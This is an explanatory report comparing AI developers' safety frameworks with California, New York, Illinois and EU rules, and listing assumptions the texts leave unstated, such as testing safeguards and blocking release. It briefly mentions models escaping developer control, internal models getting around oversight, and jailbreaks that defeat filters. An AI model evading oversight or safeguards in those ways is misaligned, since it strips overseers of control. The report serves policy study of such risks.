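# What AI safety policies leave unstated because their drafters found it obvious

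## What are AI safety frameworks, and which laws rely on them?

An AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its most capable models. Such a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack largely on its own, or escape its developer's control. These events are unlikely but would do very great harm. Companies began publishing these frameworks in 2023 as voluntary policies. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to have one and follow it. New York will do the same from January 2027, and Illinois from January 2028.

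The people who write these texts, in companies and in legislatures, share much knowledge that they don't write down. For example, a developer can promise to apply safeguards without promising to check that they work, or promise to test a model without specifying that the tested model is the one customers will get. Specialists find both conditions obvious, but leaving them out matters legally because the state laws hold each company to its own wording.

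### How a framework works

Frameworks differ in vocabulary and length, but most follow the same sequence. Biological weapons serve as the example here.

1. **Name a severe risk.** The developer decides which harms the document covers, for instance that a model helps a person without specialist training to make a dangerous pathogen.
2. **Set a capability threshold.** This is a level of model ability that, once reached, triggers stronger safeguards. A developer might place it at the point where a model gives substantial practical help to someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology.
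3. **Test the model.** Staff or outside evaluators give the model question sets and planning tasks, or run trials with volunteers, and compare the results with the threshold. Much depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability. They may give it tools, allow it many attempts, or use a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.
4. **Apply safeguards.** A safeguard is any measure for reducing a risk from a model; many texts call it a mitigation. Examples are filters that block dangerous answers, limits on who gets access, and security around the model's weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned and that a thief could copy.
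5. **Decide on release.** Senior staff review the test results and the safeguards, then release the model, restrict it or hold it back. Some developers support the decision with a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

This design is appealing because a developer needs expensive protections only once a model can do serious harm. But it depends heavily on testing. If testers underestimate a model's capabilities, the developer will classify it as below the threshold and won't apply the stronger safeguards.

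Internal use, meaning a developer's own use of a model before or without releasing it, already poses risks, since it exposes the weights to theft and may let the model act inside the company's systems. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on that model's tests and safeguards. The card records how the developer applied its framework, which is a standing policy, to that model.

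### From company policy to statute

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. In May 2024, around an AI summit in Seoul, leading developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories promised to publish a framework and to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

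Twenty companies have signed the Seoul text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The report compares nine state, international and industry regimes. CSIS counts the Seoul text among the lightest and thinks it probably reflects negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a more demanding bill than the later SB 53. It imposed duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors, and included a provision for shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report emphasized transparency. The legislature tried to carry out that report with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. According to the law's findings, the major developers had already made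 frameworks "an industry best practice", but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The legislature therefore made these frameworks, which companies had invented, compulsory.

CSIS sees the same pattern elsewhere, with the most demanding state bills failing and bills that mirrored industry practice becoming law. It says the regimes are alike because many of the same companies, academics and advocacy groups advised on all of them. As a result, a gap in the company documents can end up in a statute without any legislator having chosen it.

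### How SB 53 turns a company's wording into a rule

The Act's main duties apply to "large frontier developers", roughly those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, archived in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. Three follow the sequence above: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations that respond to the test results, and a review of those mitigations before the developer releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The other seven are outside standards, third-party assessment, updates to the framework, security of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, and risks from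 internal use.

Several reporting duties surround the framework:

- With each new or substantially modified model, the developer publishes a transparency report, which can form part of the system card. It summarises the risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
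- It reports any critical safety incident, the Act's category of event that developers must report to the state, within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The Act also protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers or violations. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

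The Act sets no standard for the framework's content. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis from the week the bill passed, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The statute itself says only "how", but the analysts' "whether" suggests they thought a developer could address a topic by explaining that it does little about it.

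The penalty clause holds large developers to the wording of their own frameworks. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can pursue. Suppose two companies each release a model without testing it for biological risk. One promised in its framework to test every new model for biological risk before release, so it has broken its framework and can be fined. The other promised only that staff would consider such tests where appropriate, so it probably has not broken its framework, although both companies did the same thing.

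A developer can also change its promises without needing anyone's approval, though the Act requires it to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the framework requirement starts to apply to a company.

A framework that skipped one of the ten topics would not comply with the Act, and failing to publish a compliant framework is itself a violation. It is less clear how much detail is enough, because the Act sets no minimum. Soon after the signing, a commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a plain-language summary by a forum user called tlevin, objected that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risk. tlevin answered that companies cannot stay silent, because they must publish a framework and risk summaries, and that the Act "probably" requires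 enough detail for the ban to do good on balance, depending on how the state implements it.

The legislature seems to have known that it was trusting developers to be careful. In its last finding, it declares an intent to create transparency and adds that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Yet no operative section of the Act imposes a general duty of care.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

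New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and again in amended form on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of California's text but requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with broad power to make rules. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, finds no such power in California's Act.

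On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors will check whether companies comply "with their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so they will have little basis for checking a promise that a company never wrote down.

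The European Union's AI Act imposes four broadly worded duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models: evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out measures signatories can take to meet them. The Code is much more specific than the state laws about what a framework must contain, and it also covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation.

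The table compares the three state laws. The Illinois column uses the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one the governor signed.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Framework must describe | how the developer "approaches" ten topics | "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | how it "approaches" the same ten |
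| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | none | none | yearly |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Text | AGORA | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine regard them as a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. Congress could still displace that standard. The White House has urged federal legislation that would override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

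California's law is the only one of the three in force so far, so its early practice matters more. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the state's choices in implementing the Act will have consequences across the United States and abroad. There is still little official evidence, as the Office of Emergency Services' first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027.

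### Unstated assumptions and literal compliance

Suppose a lease requires a landlord to fit a smoke alarm on every floor, and the landlord fits the alarms without batteries. The lease's drafter thought it too obvious to mention that the alarms should work. The need for working alarms is an unstated assumption, which is a requirement or condition that a text's drafters took for granted and did not write down. The landlord's conduct is literal compliance, which means satisfying the words of a rule without achieving its purpose. A better lease would contain a verifiable requirement, one worded so that a third party can determine whether the landlord has met it. For example, it might require that each alarm sound when someone presses the test button and that the landlord record a test every year.

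Some gaps in a lease have other causes. The tenants may have asked for yearly inspections and given them up in negotiation when the landlord refused, so both sides knew the clause was missing. Or the tenants may have wanted a fire alarm that burnt toast never sets off, which no manufacturer knew how to build.

AI rules have gaps of all these kinds. New York's original act required a yearly independent audit, but the amended act dropped it after fierce opposition, so the drafters cannot have left it out because it seemed too obvious to mention. Other gaps reflect the state of the science. No developer can yet prove by testing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a law demanding that proof would not make it possible. Clearer drafting would not close either kind of gap, because it can only supply what drafters took for granted.

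Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the text, and the best evidence is drafting history. If a requirement appears in an earlier version but not a later one, as with New York's audit requirement, somebody decided to remove it. If no draft ever mentioned the requirement, the drafters may have found it obvious, overlooked it, or been quietly reluctant to include it.

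## Which expert assumptions do frameworks and laws leave unstated?

Many promises in a framework depend on unstated assumptions, including the ten below. A promise to run tests, for example, does little good if nobody acts on the results. Specialists rarely argue for these assumptions because they see them as part of what "safeguard" or "test" means.

1. Someone tests whether the safeguards work. A filter that stops every dangerous request its designers thought of may still miss one in an unusual phrasing, so engineers treat an untested filter as a guess.
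2. A failed test blocks release. A test that cannot change the decision gives no protection.
3. The tested model is the one people use. More training or new tools can change what a model does, so a result holds only for the version that produced it.
4. Testing comes before internal use. The risks of internal use begin on the first day staff run the model.
5. Thresholds are measurable. Two competent teams should reach the same answer about whether a model has crossed one.
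6. The assessor is independent of the people who want the release. Someone with a launch date to meet has a reason to read an ambiguous result as a pass.
7. Someone looks for risks that are not on the list. A list contains only what its writers thought of, and new abilities can bring new dangers.
8. Someone reads the monitoring in time to act. An alert stops nothing until a person or a program responds to it.
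9. The framework does not change just before it would bind. A company that can raise a threshold the week before its model reaches it has promised very little.
10. The evaluators have enough staff and time. Rushed tests miss abilities, and a model with a missed ability looks safe in the results.

### How six texts compare

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two documents, only one of which is meant to satisfy California's SB 53. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and the company meets the law's requirements through "separate compliance frameworks". Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 as its framework under SB 53. Its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, and OpenAI (2026) says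 it "remains the foundation".

Because of this split, the attorney general may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document. The table below rates Anthropic on its voluntary policy and OpenAI on its two documents together, so some of the promises it credits to them may not be enforceable.

The ratings for Google DeepMind and xAI are based on passages quoted in two comparisons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and first proposed policies of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve companies' documents. Both comparisons use version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and the text xAI published in August 2025, and either company may have revised its wording since.

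"Stated" means a firm commitment or duty covers the usual case. "Partly" means the text covers only some models or risks, lets the company choose, or addresses the subject without settling the point. SB 53 can hardly score higher than "partly" because it mostly requires developers to describe an approach they choose themselves. A dash means neither comparison covers the point.

| Assumption | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | SB 53 | EU Code |
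|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tests whether safeguards work | Partly | Stated | Stated | Partly | Partly | Stated |
| A failed test blocks release | Partly | Stated | Partly | Partly | Absent | Stated |
| The tested model is the one people use | Partly | Partly | – | – | Partly | Partly |
| Testing comes before internal use | Absent | Partly | – | – | Partly | Partly |
| Thresholds are measurable | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Stated |
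| The assessor is independent | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Stated |
| Someone looks for unlisted risks | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated |
| Someone reads the monitoring in time | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| The framework does not change just before it binds | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Evaluators have enough staff and time | Partly | Absent | – | – | Absent | Stated |

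### Testing and release

OpenAI makes the clearest promise to test safeguards. In its voluntary document, it says that for each one it will "identify methods to measure their efficacy and an efficacy threshold", a result the safeguard has to reach. In its legal document, it commits more loosely to evaluations that help it "understand and assess the effectiveness of our safeguards and mitigations". Google DeepMind describes an internal process for evaluating the "effectiveness and limitations of mitigations". Anthropic promises to keep running attack exercises and rewarding outsiders who break its filters, but its regular risk reports need only list the safeguards "along with discussion of their effectiveness", a discussion it could write without new tests. xAI lists metrics that it "may utilize".

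The companies differ more on whether a bad result stops a release. OpenAI will not deploy a model until its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but its leadership can reject the advice of the internal group that reviews the evidence. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the rival's release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

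Anthropic once promised more than this. Under the first version of its policy, as the research institute GovAI recounts in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite removed that unconditional promise. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models able to automate AI research:

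- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own precautions are weaker than theirs.

In other cases, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing. It reasons that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Critics can dispute that argument, but Anthropic removed the commitment deliberately and published its reasons, so obviousness does not explain this gap.

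METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, including xAI's. Stelling and colleagues scored how firmly each company promised to stop if its safeguards fell short, and gave none more than 50 percent. The findings differ because METR counts passages about stopping even if they don't oblige the company to stop. xAI, for example, writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

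SB 53 requires a developer to describe its review before release, but does not make the release depend on what the review finds.

OpenAI aims its evaluations at the "deployment candidate model", but models it fine-tunes or compresses from one already cleared ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Anthropic evaluates each model its risk reports cover but does not specify which version it tests.

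Frameworks cover internal use less well than release. Under its policy, Anthropic will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed in public. The company seems to do more in practice, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on a review process before internal deployment, but the policy does not require such a process. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the frontier, while its legal framework covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they get around oversight.

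### Thresholds and the people who judge them

OpenAI defines some risk thresholds more precisely than others. A model reaches the highest level for AI self-improvement when developing a new generation of model takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. The threshold for biological weapons is looser and refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice. For large-scale manipulation, one of four risks in its legal framework, the company gives no levels and calls its approach "exploratory".

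Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how a phrase can seem clear to its drafters but not to its readers. In February 2026 the company set the threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the progress of AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic (2026) specified the first. In July it decided that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady but would have been far slower without AI, and added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The February wording relied on an unstated assumption that one round of comments exposed, but the remaining difficulty is a measurement problem that better drafting cannot solve.

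Google DeepMind, by contrast, made its framework less specific. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 2.0 described a model that accelerates AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. Version 3.0 has "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Someone chose to remove the number, possibly because the company had decided it was wrong.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. The policy is unusually exact about who may act as an outside reviewer, and a third party could verify its conditions. The reviewing organisation may have no financial interest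 in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers may have no financial interest or close personal relationship there. But the company must commission such a review only if the trust requests one, or if a model can automate AI research and the public report omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

OpenAI "may solicit" outside input under its legal framework. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the August text dropped that commitment. Google DeepMind used to name three internal councils with a role in governance. It now refers to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who decides.

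### Monitoring, revisions and resources

Every text in the table mentions monitoring or incident response, but none appears to set a time within which someone must look at an alert. OpenAI comes closest. It lists monitors catching malicious users "within an acceptable time frame" among the claims a safeguard might have to support. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI analyse them, which it calls "eyes on everything". SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so the deadline may start later if a company reads its alerts late.

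No text in the table appears to bar a company from revising its framework shortly before a threshold would apply, though the texts do provide for disclosing changes. Anthropic publishes a new version, with a log of the differences, after board approval and no later than the day it takes effect. OpenAI publishes material changes to its legal framework within 30 days, the same limit as in SB 53, so an outsider may learn of a change only after the release it affected.

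In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its voluntary framework before any model reached the "Critical" level. At that level, the framework calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

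Anthropic's record shows why staff and time belong on the list. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. More seriously, some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The company judged it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. It also concluded that testing every three months had led teams to test more often but less thoroughly, and it extended the interval to six months. The original drafters had set a schedule and assumed that good testing would fit into it. The current policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for the "allocation of sufficient resources" but sets no minimum for staff or testing time.

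### What the EU Code writes out

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice puts more of these assumptions in writing than any other text in the table. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company following the Code might publish, and the table's ratings for the Code rely largely on this draft. METR wrote it in the voice of a hypothetical developer and identified which parts come from the Code, SB 53, or METR itself. METR cautions that the draft may not fully comply with either text and does not believe it would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

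The hypothetical developer goes ahead with development, sale or use only after judging the risk acceptable. It always examines cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, then consults incident data, outside research and regulators to find further risks. An earlier version of the draft adds open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour. The developer also checks whether its safeguards work. It gives independent evaluators access to the most capable versions of the model, including versions with minimal safety training, because refusals of dangerous requests can obscure what a model is able to do.

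METR also specifies when to test. The developer fully assesses a model before putting it on the market and again when its abilities or configuration change materially. It reassesses its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It runs lighter tests at each doubling of effective computing power (a measure that combines raw computation with better methods), before new teams get access, and before the model runs significant internal operations. These trigger points are partly METR's own suggestions, and the draft has a blank where a real company would have to justify its choice. The Code is less exact about internal use, so it rates only "partly" there.

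Measure 4.1 of the Code, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define levels of risk that "are measurable", including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer must therefore decide how it would treat a more dangerous model before it has one to sell. In METR's example for cyberattacks, a model reaches the threshold when it can solve, half the time, hacking exercises that would take a median human expert eight hours. An outsider with the same exercises could check the result. But the Code does not prescribe METR's threshold, so a signatory could pick a vaguer one and argue that it is still measurable. OpenAI's legal framework, which also serves as the public summary that the Code requires, gives no risk levels for manipulation, though the fuller document that signatories send to the EU's AI Office may contain some.

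The Code still relies heavily on the word "appropriate". The risk levels in Measure 4.1 must be "appropriate" and may use "other suitable metrics". Safeguards must be appropriate and sufficiently robust against people trying to defeat them, and the company must assign appropriate resources to managing risk. Signatories also commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as one that "goes beyond best practice". The Code thus addresses a subject that SB 53 omits, but leaves largely undefined how much is enough. A model can also skip outside evaluation if it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed, so the scope of this exemption depends heavily on how strictly the AI Office reads that phrase.

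By August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines are based on the Act, not the Code, so a signatory that departs from the Code doesn't automatically break the law, but it does lose its simplest defence.

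Vague wording protects companies less in the EU than in California, because a European regulator can decide that what a company considered appropriate was not enough.

### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of what the companies have committed to in writing. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100 percent. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern that work, with equal weight for each of the four areas. A phrase such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

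Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, xAI 16 and Cohere, in last place, 8. The median was 18. A company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, which means that much of what is missing from one company's document already exists in a competitor's.

The gap is wider in governance, where the combined best practices would score 75 percent against a median of 20, than in risk analysis, where they would score 39 against a median of 17. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy governance practices from banking or aviation but mostly have not, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If they are right, companies could close much of the governance gap by writing down what other industries already know, but closing the gap in risk analysis would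 first require research.

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. OpenAI had done better in an earlier version of its framework, where it included a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make the same point more strongly in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, in a series that represents only its authors' views. They compare developing advanced AI to crossing a minefield, where people should avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for those they still can't detect. In the five frameworks they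 read, companies did best at the first task and largely ignored the third.

The three authors also show how the wording hides an assumption. Where Google DeepMind described safeguards for "models that pose risks of severe harm through misuse", they insert "we assess to" before "pose", because the company can act only on what its tests detect. OpenAI acknowledges in its later framework that tests can miss abilities, and now treats a test result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

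Collman and colleagues also want companies to publish their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, including from causes nobody has identified. One objection is that these estimates would be guesses and critics would attack them. They reply that such criticism is largely the point, because critics cannot correct an estimate they cannot see. This reply is more convincing for known risks than for unidentified ones, because it is hard to see what evidence could correct an estimate for a risk nobody has imagined. A company can still describe how it searches for new risks without estimating their probability.

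The three authors believe that companies leave these assumptions out because honest estimates would frighten investors and legislators. They infer this from the companies' incentives and have no direct evidence of motives. They also think that superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, and a reader who doubts that will find some of the omissions less alarming.

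Both critiques find the same weakness in risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company is willing to accept. Meta received the highest score on this from Stelling and colleagues, at 22 percent. Several companies describe the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But none of the twelve companies stated how likely such harm would have to be before the risk became unacceptable. Without that figure, an outsider cannot tell whether a safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts is good enough.

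Internal audit, in which staff outside the chain of command check how a company manages its risks, was rarer still. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent, because it placed its framework under its ordinary internal audit. It was unclear whether those auditors would examine the risks themselves or only whether staff had followed procedure. Under Anthropic's policy, the yearly outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that staff wrote every report on time without checking whether the safeguards described in them work.

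The scores measure what companies have written, and their practices can be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, a document much like a system card. A company with strong internal practices but a short framework would score badly. The criteria also measure whether a process exists but not how good it is, so a company can earn points for a threshold set too high.

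Stelling and colleagues also chose the benchmark. They took the criteria from a risk management framework that Campos, one of the co-authors, had published with others, and they describe it as an aspiration rather than current practice. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other raters rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while the rating project AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and published model documentation, gave Meta 5 and Google DeepMind 20. Small differences between companies therefore mean little. The near-universal zeros are firmer evidence because changing the weights would not alter them.

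Some of the frameworks have also changed since the study. It scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the current version would score higher on some criteria and lower on others. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish, but Anthropic now allows the external reviewers of its risk reports to publish anything except confidential information. It has also committed to explain in each report whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, which is part of what Collman and colleagues asked for. But its 50 percent score for promising to halt rested largely on a pause commitment that it has since withdrawn.

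## Do the rules require evidence that safeguards work?

A company can keep its promise to install safeguards even if they are weak. To find out whether they work, somebody has to attack them and compare the results with a standard. California's SB 53 sets no such standard, while OpenAI's voluntary framework promises a performance threshold for each safeguard. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model with strong hacking skills. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains detailed results of attacks on that model's safeguards, but no threshold that the safeguards had to meet.

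### What verifying a safeguard involves

Take a filter that should stop a model from helping with serious cyberattacks. Checking it properly takes six steps.

1. **Name the threat.** The developer decides who might attack and what they would want. A filter that stops a curious teenager may not stop a criminal group with time and money.
2. **Set the required level of protection.** The developer decides how often the filter may fail, given the damage one failure could do.
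3. **Test the deployed configuration against skilled attackers.** Testers attack the same model, with the same filter settings, that customers will get. Plainly worded harmful questions make a weak test, because real attackers use jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards.
4. **Compare the result with a pass mark fixed beforehand.** Almost any result can look acceptable to someone who wants to launch, so the developer writes the mark down before seeing the scores.
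5. **Act on a failure.** The developer delays the release, restricts it, or strengthens the filter and tests again.
6. **Retest after changes.** A new model, a new version of the filter or a new style of attack can each make an old result worthless.

The second and fourth steps are easy to confuse. The required level of protection is a limit on harm in the world, such as no more than one serious breach in ten years. The pass mark is a test result, such as a skilled team finding no reliable jailbreak in 500 hours. Someone has to explain why meeting the pass mark would provide the required protection.

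### Which steps the texts require

The table compares the enacted law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), with the voluntary framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025.

| Step | SB 53 | OpenAI's voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threat | Defines catastrophic risk and leaves the detail to the developer | List the plausible routes to severe harm and match safeguards to each |
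| Set the level of protection | No level | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Test against skilled attackers | Describe the approach to using third parties | Choose a way to measure each safeguard; use outside attackers if the company thinks it warranted |
| Compare with a pass mark | Describe the approach to reviewing adequacy | Set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, with no promise to publish it |
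| Act on a failure | No duty | No release at the "High" level of capability until safeguards suffice |
| Retest after changes | Describe what counts as a substantial modification | Review again if changes make the earlier report inapplicable |

The word "effectiveness" appears once in SB 53's list of ten topics, in the item on third parties. A developer must describe how it approaches using third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations". A developer could arguably meet this requirement by writing "we decide case by case whether to invite outside testers".

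The Act's publication duties have a similar gap. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise four items, none of which mentions safeguard tests. If the company's framework includes those tests in its risk assessment, the results belong in the summary. Otherwise, the company could report that it ran the tests but omit the results. The Act's ban on misleading statements would apply to a company that boasted about untested safeguards, but probably not to one that said little.

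OpenAI's framework sets out a fuller procedure. Staff compile a Safeguards Report that covers the routes to harm, the evidence on each safeguard, the limits of that evidence and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's top leadership, can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards and need little new safeguard testing.

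The weak point is the phrase "sufficiently minimize". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of this version, claimed "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published online, approved of the kinds of evidence OpenAI listed for misuse safeguards but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". A promise to reduce risk sufficiently could be made about any model, however dangerous, so it does not specify how good the evidence must be. OpenAI also promises an efficacy threshold, but this only partly solves the problem because OpenAI chooses the number later and may keep it private.

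Other companies' promises to test safeguards are looser still. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on their treatment of risk, which includes safeguards. The median company got 21 percent, and a company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54 percent. They also found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance, and a company can hardly say how well a safeguard must perform before choosing it.

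### Pairing each risk with a required level of protection

In the risk management framework that Stelling and colleagues use as their benchmark, Campos and others propose a way to connect these steps. The developer chooses two measurable proxies: a key risk indicator for how dangerous a model is, and a key control indicator for how well a safeguard works. It then ties a threshold on the first to a threshold on the second. For instance, if a model reaches a given score on hacking tests, its filters must reach a given score against skilled attackers. If they can't, the developer pauses development or deployment until they can.

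The developer also has to justify each pair by showing that a safeguard with the required score keeps the remaining risk within what the company will tolerate. For example, suppose a developer expects 200 serious attempts a year to misuse its model for a major attack, and thinks that without safeguards one in 50 would end in severe harm, or four a year. If it will tolerate only one such harm in a hundred years, the safeguards may fail in at most 0.01 ÷ 4 = 0.25 percent of attempts, so they have to stop 99.75 percent. Because the estimates could be wrong, the developer should add a safety margin to that requirement.

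The calculation requires a stated tolerance for risk, which none of the twelve companies had given. It also requires estimates that nobody can yet make with confidence, so part of the gap is an unsolved technical problem. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update by an international group of experts, lists among current limitations "the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk levels" and for choosing safeguards to match.

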